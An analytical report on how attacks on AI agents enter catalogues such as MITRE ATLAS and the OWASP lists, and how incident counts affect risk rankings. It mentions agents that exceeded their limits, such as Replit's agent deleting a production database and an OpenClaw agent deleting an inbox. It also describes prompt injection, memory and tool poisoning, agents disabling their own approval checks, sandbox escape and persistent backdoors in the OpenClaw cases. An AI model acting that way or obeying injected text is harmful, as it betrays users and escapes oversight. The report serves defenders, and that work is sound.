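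An agent's configuration is the set of files that determine which tools it has, which passwords it uses and what its standing instructions are. An attacker who can change these files does not need to fool the model again each time, because the change remains after any single agent stops and affects every agent that uses the same files. Reading the files also helps an attacker, and ATLAS has separate techniques for finding an agent's credentials, data sources, tools and activation triggers (the events that start the agent). For example, an attacker who knows that an assistant processes each message as it arrives does not have to wait for an employee to ask for a summary.

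The remaining additions describe how attackers can steal data through the agent's tools. An attacker can have the agent fetch company documents or search them for passwords, then get the results out through a tool that can write or send data. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* lists sending e-mails, editing documents and updating customer records as ways to do this. Because these actions look legitimate, the theft is hard to spot in a log of permitted actions.

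MITRE has continued to add agent techniques in 2026, and two of the names are easy to confuse. In *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, the attacker alters the tool, for instance by rewriting its description or redirecting its output. In *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, the attacker leaves the tool unchanged but plants malicious content where the tool will fetch it. Checking a tool's signature can reveal the first attack but not the second.

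Modify Prompt Construction Logic, added on 31 July 2026, concerns downloaded models. Some file formats package a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with the template that arranges its prompts. An attacker who changes the template can insert a hidden instruction into every later request without altering the weights. A developer who compares only the weights with the original would miss the change.

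### How large is ATLAS?

The figures for the first two releases in this table come from MITRE's own release notes. The 2021 figures are from the copy of MITRE (2021) in a public code repository. Vectra AI's vendor guide, *MITRE ATLAS explained*, gives the November 2025 figures and cites MITRE's changelog. For May 2026, the numbers of tactics and techniques come from AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS*, which reproduces them from MITRE's data file. The other May 2026 figures come from CyberDefenders and EC-Council, a certification body.

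| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The July 2026 file has the same 16 tactics and at least one more sub-technique, the one about prompt templates. It doesn't include totals, so the May figures are still the best complete set, though slightly out of date.

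Other pages disagree about the size of ATLAS because they count differently or confuse releases. EC-Council gives 170 techniques where AICSR gives 101, because EC-Council includes sub-techniques. AI Era's *MITRE ATLAS* repeats Vectra AI's figures for November 2025 but assigns them to the February 2026 release, although Vectra AI reports further additions in that release. Anyone who quotes a size should therefore give the release and say whether the number includes sub-techniques.

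ATLAS grew from 47 techniques and sub-techniques to 112 in roughly its first four years, then to about 170 in the next eight months. This growth mostly reflects the effort people are putting into documenting attacks, rather than attackers inventing that many new methods. Zenity had already published the matrix behind the autumn additions, and Cunningham and Dotter attribute more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase. MITRE also switched to monthly releases.

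Even so, ATLAS is about a quarter of the size of the ATT&CK matrix for company networks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for version 20 of that matrix, released on 13 October. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reports that the same release added techniques that involve AI, including prompt injection and the removal of data by AI agents. CyberDefenders' statement that ATT&CK doesn't deal with attacks on models is therefore no longer quite right, and a security team may now find the same attack under separate ATLAS and ATT&CK numbers.

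### The e-mail attack in two catalogues

Here is one way to describe the theft of the price list using ATLAS and the OWASP lists, including two preparatory steps the attacker might take.

| Step | ATLAS technique | OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes to the company's service addresses and judges from the replies whether an AI agent handles the mail | Active Scanning | None |
| The attacker learns that the assistant can search files and send mail | Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |
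| A message with a hidden passage reaches the inbox, where the reading tool will fetch it | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| The model takes the passage for an instruction | LLM Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection; ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| The assistant searches the files and reads the price list | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | LLM03 Excessive Agency; ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
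| The assistant sends the price list to the attacker | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |

The ATLAS column shows several steps at which a security team could notice the attack. The team could look for strange enquiries to service addresses, hidden text in incoming mail, a file search during a task that needs none, and a message to a recipient whom nobody in the company has written to before. The OWASP column is less helpful for this because it has no entry for the first step and uses LLM01 both for the message waiting in the inbox and for the moment when the model obeys it.

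But the ATLAS column omits the company's own mistake, which OWASP lists as Excessive Agency, because ATLAS techniques are things an attacker does. A developer who reads only the chain might add a detector at every step without considering removing a tool.

ATLAS also covers only harm that involves an adversary. Its entry *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes an attacker using an agent's tools to delete files. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database without any attacker, with much the same result, but only OWASP had an entry for this, under Rogue Agents.

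ATLAS gives each step of an attack its own maturity label. A copy of the ATLAS data, insidejob's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, lists the last step as realized, while PromptRiskDB's copy lists the discovery of tools as demonstrated. These labels don't show that a criminal has carried out the whole chain. The Copilot Studio case study, which closely resembles this chain, was an exercise.

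### Catalogues from NIST, Microsoft, Cisco and the Cloud Security Alliance

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, placed the categories of 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes on a common scale and found little agreement. NIST, MITRE and OWASP each divide prompt injection differently and share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect attacks. Much of the disagreement comes from the catalogues' different purposes.

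NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, is the most useful of these catalogues for stating exactly what an attack requires. The March 2025 edition separates predictive from generative AI and sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life when they occur. In its terms, the e-mail attacker's goal is to compromise privacy. The attacker controls a resource that the model reads, but has no access to the model, its training data or the user's prompt. A tester who records this makes clear that the attack needs only an e-mail account. Kiribuchi and colleagues found that the OWASP list lacked this kind of information.

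Microsoft's AI red team published its *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. It classifies each failure as a security or safety issue, and as new to agents or already known from other AI systems. Because it catalogues failures rather than attacks, it can include harm that involves no attacker. For example, an organisation may hand so much work to agents that its staff lose the knowledge to do it themselves, a problem with no obvious place in ATLAS or the OWASP lists.

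The red team also tested memory poisoning on an e-mail assistant much like the one considered here. The attacker's message got the assistant to store an instruction to forward certain mail. The attack worked in about 40% of trials at first. After the team told the assistant to check its memory before answering, which looked like a reasonable improvement, the attack worked in more than 80%. A catalogue entry for memory poisoning would not have revealed this effect, because the effect depends on how the particular agent uses its memory.

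Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, released in December 2025, also combines security with safety. Its structure is closer to that of ATLAS, with attackers' objectives at the top and techniques and sub-techniques below. It covers both data theft through an agent and attempts to make a chatbot produce harmful content. Many companies assign these problems to different teams, even though both may begin with the same manipulated prompt.

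The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published a control catalogue and a method for finding threats, which can be used together. The catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix (July 2025), has 243 control objectives in 18 areas, such as identity management and data security, and an auditor can ask for evidence on each one. The method, MAESTRO (February 2025), divides a system of agents into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider environment in which agents deal with one another. Its users then look for what could go wrong within each layer and between layers. A company could use MAESTRO to discover that emails from strangers can reach its file search, and then use the AI Controls Matrix to work out which access rules it should be able to prove it has in place.

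Damianakis and Psounis add a catalogue, PIAtlas, that classifies injections only by their wording, deliberately leaving out how the text arrives and what the attacker wants. Its six classes correspond to what the attacker manipulates: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily it can be read on inspection, the reason to comply, the situation presented to the model, or the form of the response. A hidden passage in an e-mail might be written as a system message and say that a deadline is near, which would put it in two classes. In ATLAS and OWASP, both techniques would fall under prompt injection. The finer division is useful for testing because a filter that detects fake system messages may well miss an appeal to urgency.

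### CWE and CVE when the model is at fault

CWE and CVE come from ordinary software, where an engineer can usually find the faulty code, correct it and release a new version. Some prompt injection flaws fit this pattern. Damianakis and Psounis cite EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and CVE-2025-53773, which could let an attacker run code through the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Injected text could make Copilot edit its own settings so that it ran commands without asking for approval. A supplier can fix that in code, for instance by protecting the settings file. The CVE record can then list which versions are affected and which are safe.

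The repair does not change the model's tendency to take the injected text for an instruction. CWE does have an entry for the general problem, CWE-1427, which covers the e-mail attack. CWE-1426 covers software that does not properly validate what a generative model produces. Both entries describe weaknesses in the product around the model, which a developer can address, but they do not record how easily a particular model follows injected instructions.

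That is a matter of degree, so it fits poorly in a vulnerability register. A model's output varies by chance, so Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's task as finding the text with the highest probability of success. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible texts of 50 tokens, too many for anyone to test. In two public contests whose entries the researchers collected, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective, so even a vulnerable system withstands most attempts.

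CVE records list versions as affected or unaffected and have no standard field for an attack's success rate. If a supplier retrains a model and cuts that rate from 20% to 5%, the new version is still affected, and listing it that way hides the improvement.

Version numbers are also a problem, because many applications rent their model from another company, which may replace it while the application keeps its version number. The application's record would still look accurate, even though the application's exposure had changed. Damianakis and Psounis note that a model's particular vulnerabilities depend more on its family and training than on how capable it is, so the change could be for the worse.

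The same model can be harmless in a chatbot without tools and dangerous in an assistant that can read files and send mail. A CVE record for the model itself would cover both products, and their owners could not tell from it which of them had to act. Some of the failures in the OWASP lists also hardly qualify for a CVE record. For example, a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong date for a flight has produced misinformation, but no attacker was involved and nobody exploited a flaw.

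If the e-mail assistant were a public product, its supplier could obtain a CVE number for the flaw that allowed the theft of the price list, block mail to unknown recipients and mark the new version as safe. Six months later, the supplier might add a tool for calendar invitations, and an attacker could use it to send out the price list in a meeting description. This would count as a separate vulnerability with its own CVE number and fix, so the register would list two repaired flaws even though the model still followed instructions from strangers.

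## How does a new attack become a catalogue entry?

A new attack can receive several records, including a CVE number, between its first demonstration and when it is included in a ranked list. The table shows the usual path. No single organisation is in charge of the process, and many attacks skip a step or go through two steps in reverse order.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
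| Demonstration, or discovery in an incident | The researcher or investigator | An attack that works, or traces of one that did |
| Disclosure to the supplier | The finder | Enough detail for the supplier to reproduce the attack |
| Advisory or CVE number | The supplier, or another body with authority to assign numbers | An exploitable flaw in a product that outsiders can obtain |
| Shared name | Nobody; a name lasts if people use it | None |
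| ATLAS case study | MITRE, often after an outside submission | A step-by-step account of an incident or exercise |
| ATLAS technique | MITRE | At least a success in a research setting |
| Place in OWASP's LLM list | Practitioners, by vote | Their judgement, and to a lesser extent recorded incidents |

The evidence required doesn't get steadily stronger as an attack moves toward a catalogue entry. A CVE number requires a flaw in a particular product, but a laboratory result can be enough for a technique to enter ATLAS.

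Naming is the least regulated step. The programmer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, and others adopted the term. Catalogue makers also change names later. In September 2025 MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation, so readers can no longer find the technique under the name used in older test reports.

MITRE depends heavily on outsiders for case studies and techniques. Its Secure AI project, run with member companies, lets anyone propose techniques, mitigations and case studies, according to Cunningham and Dotter. A proposal doesn't have to describe a criminal attack. MITRE based new techniques for generative AI on cases from 2023 that users or researchers had discovered. One was a leak in ChatGPT's plugins, through which a malicious website could take over a chat and extract its history. Another was PoisonGPT,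 a demonstration in which researchers altered a model so that it gave false information.

### OpenClaw: four attacks in ten days

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an AI assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, use its owner's accounts and load skills, all without constant supervision. MITRE's report on OpenClaw (2026) dates four attacks to the period from 25 January to 3 February 2026.

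In the first, researcher Jamieson O'Reilly searched the public internet and found hundreds of control panels that outsiders could reach, according to PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of the ATLAS case study. The agent's configuration file contained credentials for connected applications. O'Reilly could also use the chat window to have the agent run its skills, which led to full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran. The attack needed no hidden instructions because a visitor to the panel could give the agent orders openly.

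On 26 January, researchers demonstrated a poisoned skill on ClawdHub, a public registry where developers share skills for OpenClaw. A malicious prompt hidden in the skill got the agent to run code of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. The researchers also exploited flaws in an API to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

The attack of 1 February needed one click on a link to a malicious web page. The page used the visitor's browser to send commands to OpenClaw's gateway, a program on the visitor's computer. With those commands, the attacker could change the agent's configuration, turn off user confirmation requests, and run commands directly on the computer instead of inside the sandbox. The attack took milliseconds. This is the only one of the four attacks for which MITRE's report gives a CVE number, CVE-2026-25253.

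Two days later, the security company HiddenLayer showed that reading a web page was enough for an agent to suffer lasting damage from an attacker. Text on the page imitated the control markers that structure the model's input, and the model responded by calling a tool that runs commands. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* explains that the attack added instructions to a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which made the agent silently wait for commands from the attacker's server from then on.

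Zenity Labs independently reached much the same result in *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*. The attacker uses an indirect prompt injection to connect the agent to a chat channel they control, then alters a different instruction file, SOUL.md, to keep access. *OpenClaw or Open Door?* (Underhill, 2026) reported this on 4 February and pointed out that the attack exploited no software vulnerability. Such attacks can therefore bypass the CVE step. PromptRiskDB links no CVE to its copy of the 25 January case or to its copy of the HiddenLayer case, *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*.

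MITRE published its investigation on 9 February, 15 days after the first attack and six days after the last. The report describes the four cases as incidents, but researchers carried out all of them. PromptRiskDB's copies label the first and last as exercises, and MITRE's text calls the second a proof of concept and the third an exercise. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) refers to techniques that "adversaries rely on", but its evidence comes from what researchers chose to try. Four cases are also too few to show which techniques criminals would use most.

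The report matches the attacks to 14 techniques and suggests mitigations for 11 of them, such as human approval before the agent sends data out. For the other three, the mitigation column reads "Still Under Investigation":

- Malicious Link, in which the user opens a harmful page
- Modify AI Agent Configuration, in which the attacker switches off the agent's security features
- Escape to Host, in which commands leave the isolated environment and run on the computer itself

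These three are the successive steps of the one-click attack. OpenClaw's developers could fix the flaw behind CVE-2026-25253, although users would still have to install the new version. A company building a different agent got a clear account of how such an attack works but no advice on stopping these steps. MITRE had added Modify AI Agent Configuration to ATLAS more than four months earlier and named it among the common techniques in the OpenClaw cases, so advice was missing even for a technique it had already catalogued.

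### Seven techniques, new and already demonstrated

MITRE says it "discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw", but adds in the next sentence that all the techniques were fairly mature, having been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. "New" can therefore only mean new to ATLAS.

The report doesn't identify the seven. Most of the 14 techniques in its table are older, and some date from 2021. Six of the seven are probably the techniques created on 30 January 2026, according to the July 2026 data file from MITRE (2026): Malicious Link, Escape to Host, Exploitation for Credential Access, Exploitation for Defense Evasion, Poisoned AI Agent Tool, and AI Agent (using a victim's agent as a channel for the attacker's commands). The seventh is probably Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool. It is no longer in the file, but its number falls in the same sequence and its description mentions OpenClaw's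 registry.

If those are the seven, four of them have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary networks. Intruders were escaping from containers before AI agents existed, for example. OpenClaw made this easier, because an attacker who can edit the agent's settings can tell it to run its tools outside the sandbox. ATLAS had no entry for this, so MITRE wrote one.

The maturity label adds to the confusion. A technique can qualify as "demonstrated" through exercises like the OpenClaw attacks alone, so it can be both new to ATLAS and already demonstrated when MITRE adds it. The description "unique to OpenClaw" is harder to defend, because a technique that someone has demonstrated elsewhere isn't unique to one product.

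### How long did other attacks wait?

Earlier attacks took much longer to document than six to 15 days. The table shows the documentation lag for three of them and for SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API as a command channel. The ATLAS dates, except the one for the OpenClaw report, come from MITRE's data file. The lag is approximate where only the month of the first demonstration is given.

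| Attack | First public demonstration or naming | Catalogue entry | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | OWASP LLM01, 1 August 2023 | 10 to 11 months |
| | | ATLAS, LLM Prompt Injection, 25 October 2023 | About 13 months |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | OWASP LLM01, 1 August 2023 | 5 to 6 months |
| | | ATLAS, Indirect, 25 October 2023 | About 8 months |
| | | CWE-1427, 19 November 2024 | About 21 months |
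| Poisoned tool descriptions | April 2025 | OWASP ASI04, 9 December 2025 | About 8 months |
| | | ATLAS, Poisoned AI Agent Tool, 30 January 2026 | About 10 months |
| | | ATLAS, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, 30 March 2026 | About 12 months |
| | | ATLAS, Definition and Instructions, 31 July 2026 | About 16 months |
| SesameOp | 3 November 2025 | ATLAS, AI Service API, 24 December 2025 | 51 days |
| OpenClaw attacks | 25 January to 3 February 2026 | ATLAS report with four case studies, 9 February 2026 | 6 to 15 days |

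Poisoned tool descriptions have three ATLAS dates because MITRE covered the attack in three successive entries. An agent reads a description of each connected tool to learn when and how to call it. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could put instructions in that description, where the model would read them but the user might not. MITRE first added an entry for a victim's use of a poisoned tool, then one for poisoning tools in general. It did not add a sub-technique specifically for the description until July 2026. According to that sub-technique's entry, the agent may not have to call the poisoned tool for the attack to work, since the tool's description can change how the agent uses a different, trusted one.

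The ATLAS dates are only approximate. MITRE listed the sub-technique for triggered prompt injections among its September 2025 additions, but the data file dates it to 4 November. The creation date for Malicious Link errs in the other direction, falling two days before the one-click attack it was used to describe. An error of a few weeks would not matter for the long lags but could change the SesameOp figure considerably.

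The table also makes the improvement look larger than it was. The OpenClaw row measures how quickly MITRE wrote up four cases, and most of their techniques were already in ATLAS. HiddenLayer's attack, for example, was a new case of indirect prompt injection, which had been in ATLAS since October 2023. For the three attacks that required a new idea, the shortest ATLAS lags were about 13, 8 and 10 months, and OWASP's were 10 to 11, 5 to 6, and 8 months. Neither series shows a clear trend. SesameOp is the best evidence that MITRE can now add a new technique within weeks, but it is a single case.

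### What made the catalogues faster?

Until late 2025, an ATLAS entry could wait months for the next release. MITRE lists 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, one to seven months apart, with the longest gap from March to October 2024. MITRE's data file dates the tactic Command and Control to 11 April 2024, so if the text was ready that day, readers waited about six months to see it. With the monthly releases that Cunningham and Dotter announced in May 2026, that wait would be a few weeks at most.

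A faster schedule helps only if someone has written the entries, and people outside MITRE had already drafted much of the material on agents. MITRE adapted its first agent techniques from Zenity's matrix, which supplied names, definitions and a structure. Zenity's second group of contributions included AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page lures an agent into pressing a button or copying malicious code. Zenity also contributed the SesameOp case study, which inspired the technique AI Service API.

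Rapid response reports also shorten the path by letting MITRE publish an analysis while an attack is still recent. The OpenClaw investigation combined four case studies with a diagram of the attackers' routes and a provisional list of mitigations. MITRE described it as the first in a series on agentic systems. If MITRE had waited until it had a mitigation for every technique, the other 11 rows of advice would have been delayed too.

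OWASP's LLM list changes much more slowly, with more than 20 months between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Between editions, the project publishes round-ups of major incidents, which OWASP (2026) says it has done for two years. The round-up for early 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April and was published on 14 April, according to Claw Times, a news site about agents. It describes eight incidents and matches them to entries in both OWASP lists. OWASP can do this within days because filing an incident under an existing entry requires no vote or new definition.

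The round-up includes a different kind of OpenClaw case from MITRE's. According to Claw Times, the case involves an agent with too much autonomy that deleted the contents of a user's inbox. MITRE's four cases all involve someone attacking the product. Readers who followed only MITRE would have a rather different idea of what was wrong with OpenClaw from those who followed only the other organisation.

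Filing attacks quickly can also lead to strained classifications. The round-up includes a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits. According to Claw Times's summary of the mapping, OWASP filed this partly under Excessive Agency. That entry advises developers to restrict their own applications, which would have done little to protect the agencies because the attackers used their own AI tools.

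### What speed costs

Some of the problems are clerical, such as inconsistent names and outdated numbers. The OpenClaw report refers to "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application", but MITRE's data file lists what appears to be the same technique as "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application", with a creation date in October 2025. A security team searching the file for the first name would not find it. Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool was numbered AML.T0104, but by July 2026 MITRE had replaced it with a sub-technique of AML.T0115, which also covers poisoned datasets and models. The old number still appears in D3FEND, another MITRE catalogue.

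Early entries can also be too coarse to act on. In July 2026 MITRE divided AI Agent Tool Poisoning into three sub-techniques, according to whether the attacker has tampered with the tool's description, its code or its responses. A poisoned e-mail tool, for example, could send each message correctly while adding the attacker as a hidden recipient. Training the model to distrust suspicious text would not stop this attack, because the malicious part is in the tool's code, which is not in the model's input. Someone reading the general entry in March could have missed that difference. The general entry was still more useful than having no entry until July, provided that readers came back for the revision.

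Entries based on one case also risk describing it too closely, because a single case shows little about which details an attacker could change. AI Service API, based on SesameOp, covers attackers who send commands through an AI service's programming interface. Six months later, MITRE added AI Service Web Interface for malware that does much the same through the service's ordinary web page. Defenders who had read only the first entry might have monitored API keys and accounts, but MITRE notes that the web version can avoid controls that depend on these.

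The hardest drawback to measure is the influence of companies that both contribute entries and sell defences. Zenity is one of them. In its account of the second contribution, it tells security leaders that "framework alignment is becoming a procurement signal" and says that buyers increasingly check whether a vendor maps its detections to ATLAS techniques. A company that helps write the techniques can therefore influence the checklist used to judge its own product, and it knows about upcoming techniques before its competitors do. OWASP also has commercial ties. It announced new sponsors together with the 2026 LLM list, and *OWASP GenAI Security*, an index of the project's publications, includes quarterly guides to security products and their vendors.

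None of this shows that an entry is false. HiddenLayer and Zenity Labs separately found ways to turn OpenClaw into a lasting backdoor, and both published working methods. The choice of which attacks to write up is more likely to be distorted. A vendor has good reason to document an attack that its product can detect, and much less reason to spend a month on a problem whose solution is to remove a tool or not build the agent.

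MITRE and OWASP answer such concerns mainly by pointing to the breadth of their contributors. MITRE says that well over 100 government, academic and industry organisations collaborate on ATLAS. The 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank include security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, but also banks, a hospital operator and Siemens, which must defend their own systems. Cunningham and Dotter argue that these members see the risks directly because they are among the first to adopt AI. OWASP credits hundreds of experts for its 2026 list and says the work drew on thousands of real incidents. Both organisations acknowledge the limits of their quick publications. MITRE asked readers of the OpenClaw report for corrections and further cases, and OWASP says its round-ups are not meant to be exhaustive.

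Broad participation is a reasonable defence against one company dictating the content, especially when customers review what vendors propose. It has less effect on which techniques are proposed, because reviewers can only judge the proposals they receive. Readers also have trouble checking who contributed to an entry. The ATLAS record for AI Agent Context Poisoning gives a description, dates and a maturity level, but its list of references is empty and it has no field for the contributor. A buyer who wants to know whether a vendor helped write the entry for a technique its product detects has to look in the release notes or on the vendor's website.

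## How are the risks ranked, and what do incident counts show?

ATLAS does not rank its techniques by importance, but OWASP ranks the risks on its LLM list. For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked practitioners' opinions against incident records.

### How OWASP combined a vote with records

According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records by risk. They sorted 6,639 records, and the remaining 14% or so lacked enough detail. Hundreds of practitioners also voted on which risks mattered most. Their vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking, and the incident data counted for one quarter.

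The project leaders chose this split because they regard the list as a consensus product and didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes. They consider a quarter of the weight enough to move an entry by a tier when vote and data are far apart. If the final score were simply a weighted average of the two ranks, a risk ranked tenth in the vote and second in the data would score 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, so a disagreement of eight places would move it by two.

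OWASP uses the word "incident" loosely here. A record in a vulnerability database describes a flaw that someone could exploit. Researchers often find these flaws before attackers do, so a record may represent thousands of victims or none. Records in the AI-harm database should describe harm that occurred. When the two are counted together, each risk's share depends partly on how many records come from each database. A chatbot's wrong answer rarely qualifies for a CVE number, so most of the misinformation records presumably came from the AI-harm database. Adding another thousand vulnerability records would probably have reduced misinformation's share of the total.

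Vulnerability databases also overlap, so merging them counts some flaws more than once unless the duplicates are removed. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, searched three databases for flaws in 230 open-source AI components and retrieved 3,790 records, of which 902 were duplicates.

### Where vote and data parted

The vote and the data matched closely on Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency. Invicti calls Sensitive Information Disclosure the only entry on which they fully agree, while Michael Bargury of Zenity says in OWASP's announcement that the agreement is clearest on Excessive Agency. If they did agree on Excessive Agency, the vote alone would have put it at or near third place. In that case, its rise from sixth reflects a change in practitioners' opinions more than the new data.

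Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident data. OWASP's explanation is that a model's output now often directly triggers a decision or a tool call, so a wrong answer leads to a wrong action. Invicti suspects that many voters were still thinking of chatbots, where a person reads the answer first. Because the incident data carried only a quarter of the weight, the low vote limited the entry's rise to two places, from ninth to seventh.

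Prompt injection was the opposite case. Voters put it first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone. OWASP must therefore have compared more than ten categories. Prompt injection still came first overall, which a weighted average of ranks could hardly have produced. Under such an average, it would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If voters and data both placed Sensitive Information Disclosure second, that category would have ranked first with a lower score of 2.

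OWASP must therefore have used a finer measure than ranks, such as scores that give more weight to a large lead in the vote, or made an allowance for injection's low count. According to ReversingLabs, the balance between vote and data determines every final rank, but Invicti writes that injection ranks first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low count. If Invicti is right, the ranking depends on that explanation being true.

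### The defence effect

OWASP calls its explanation the "defense effect". Security teams work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database, and the count understates the risk there would be without their work. Similarly, low measles rates in a country that vaccinates nearly all its children are no reason to stop vaccinating.

Limiting an agent's permissions can keep an attack out of the incident databases even when the attack fools the model. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that a breach shrinks to "a log entry" when the fooled agent can access only one record, and few companies publish their log entries. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, says attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, better models can't explain the low incident count, but tighter permissions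 might.

However, the count would be just as low if few attackers tried or if victims never noticed, so it doesn't prove that the defences work. Invicti overstates the evidence when it says that low counts "mean the defenses are working". The same argument could protect any well-known fear from contrary evidence, because a low count could always be explained by people taking the risk seriously.

Even if the defence effect is real, it justifies less than a first-place ranking suggests. It gives a company good reason to keep its existing controls, but a company deciding where to spend its next €100,000 also needs to know which attacks still get through. If successful defence were the only reason for prompt injection's low count, few of those attacks would be getting through.

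### What goes into a recorded count

The possible reasons for a low count are easier to separate if one writes the count as a product:

**recorded count = attempts × share that succeed × share detected × share disclosed × share given that label**

Each share applies to the cases left after the previous step. Misinformation needs no attacker, so an "attempt" in that case is any occasion when the model could give a harmful wrong answer. For a flaw found by a researcher, the first two terms describe how hard researchers looked and how often they succeeded. The defence effect applies to the share of attempts that succeed.

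In the following example, all the numbers are invented.

| | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Share that succeed | 0.5%, leaving 5,000 | 10%, leaving 2,000 |
| Share detected | 20%, leaving 1,000 | 60%, leaving 1,200 |
| Share disclosed | 10%, leaving 100 | 25%, leaving 300 |
| Share given that label | 30%, leaving 30 | 90%, leaving 270 |

Suppose a successful injection costs its victim $20,000 on average and a harmful wrong answer costs $5,000. Injection then causes $100 million of damage and misinformation causes $10 million, yet the database contains nine times as many records of misinformation as of injection.

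Without the defences in this example, perhaps 5% of injections would succeed, and the database would show 300 injections instead of 30, slightly more than the 270 incidents of misinformation. The defences are therefore one reason that injection ranks second. But even with them, 5,000 injections succeed, compared with 2,000 harmful wrong answers. If people noticed, published and correctly labelled injections as often as wrong answers, the database would show 675 injections, and injection would rank first. A company that attributed the low count to good defences alone would miss nearly all the damage from these injections.

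### Injections filed under their consequences

Eric's (2026) Chinese-language guide, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring holds the ways into a system, the middle ring holds amplifiers such as Excessive Agency, and the centre holds the impacts. One attack can cross all three rings, but a record of it might mention only the impact, such as the leaked price list in the e-mail attack. If a classifier gives the attack only one label, the other risks involved are not counted.

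This would fit the direction of both large gaps. Victims and journalists usually know what happened, but often not how it began. A victim can see misinformation, but an injection may be hidden in white text in a message that nobody kept.

Vulnerability records have a similar problem. Ma and colleagues give the example of a flaw in the agent framework Langroid. An attacker induces an agent to write a malicious expression, which the software then evaluates. This can give the attacker control of the machine. Ma and colleagues call the flaw code injection, which accurately describes the fault in the code but omits the fact that the attacker had to manipulate a model first.

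The best evidence on labelling comes from *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), which collected 295 GitHub security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related components. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 100 by hand using OWASP's 2025 list, giving each advisory as many labels as it needed. Supply Chain applied to 44% of the sample, Excessive Agency to 20% and Prompt Injection to 18%, and 37% received more than one label. Prompt Injection was among the three most common risks in this hand-labelled sample, but it fell outside the top ten in OWASP's incident data.

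The comparison isn't exact. GitHub's advisories concern software packages that other developers build on, which helps explain the high figure for supply chain. The sample also contained nothing from an AI-harm database, and in a sample of 100, the difference between 20% and 18% means little. Still, the study shows that records can contain a good number of injections that their standard fields don't identify. Shifat and colleagues point out that the advisory format has no field for the model's part in an attack.

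Ma and colleagues give a reason not to expect too much from relabelling. Five researchers reconstructed how an attacker would exploit each of their 2,888 vulnerabilities, and found that only 41 of the attacks, or 1.4%, required the model to do something. Another 75 vulnerabilities were flaws in LLM systems that an attacker could exploit without involving the model, such as a component that ran malicious code while loading a model file. The researchers considered the remaining 2,772 unrelated to LLMs. The 1.4% is much lower than Shifat and colleagues' share, partly because Ma and colleagues started from every recorded flaw in the 230 components and excluded doubtful cases.

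The 41 flaws were unusually serious, with 51% rated critical. Ranking risks by number of incidents doesn't account for this, because critical and trivial flaws count equally.

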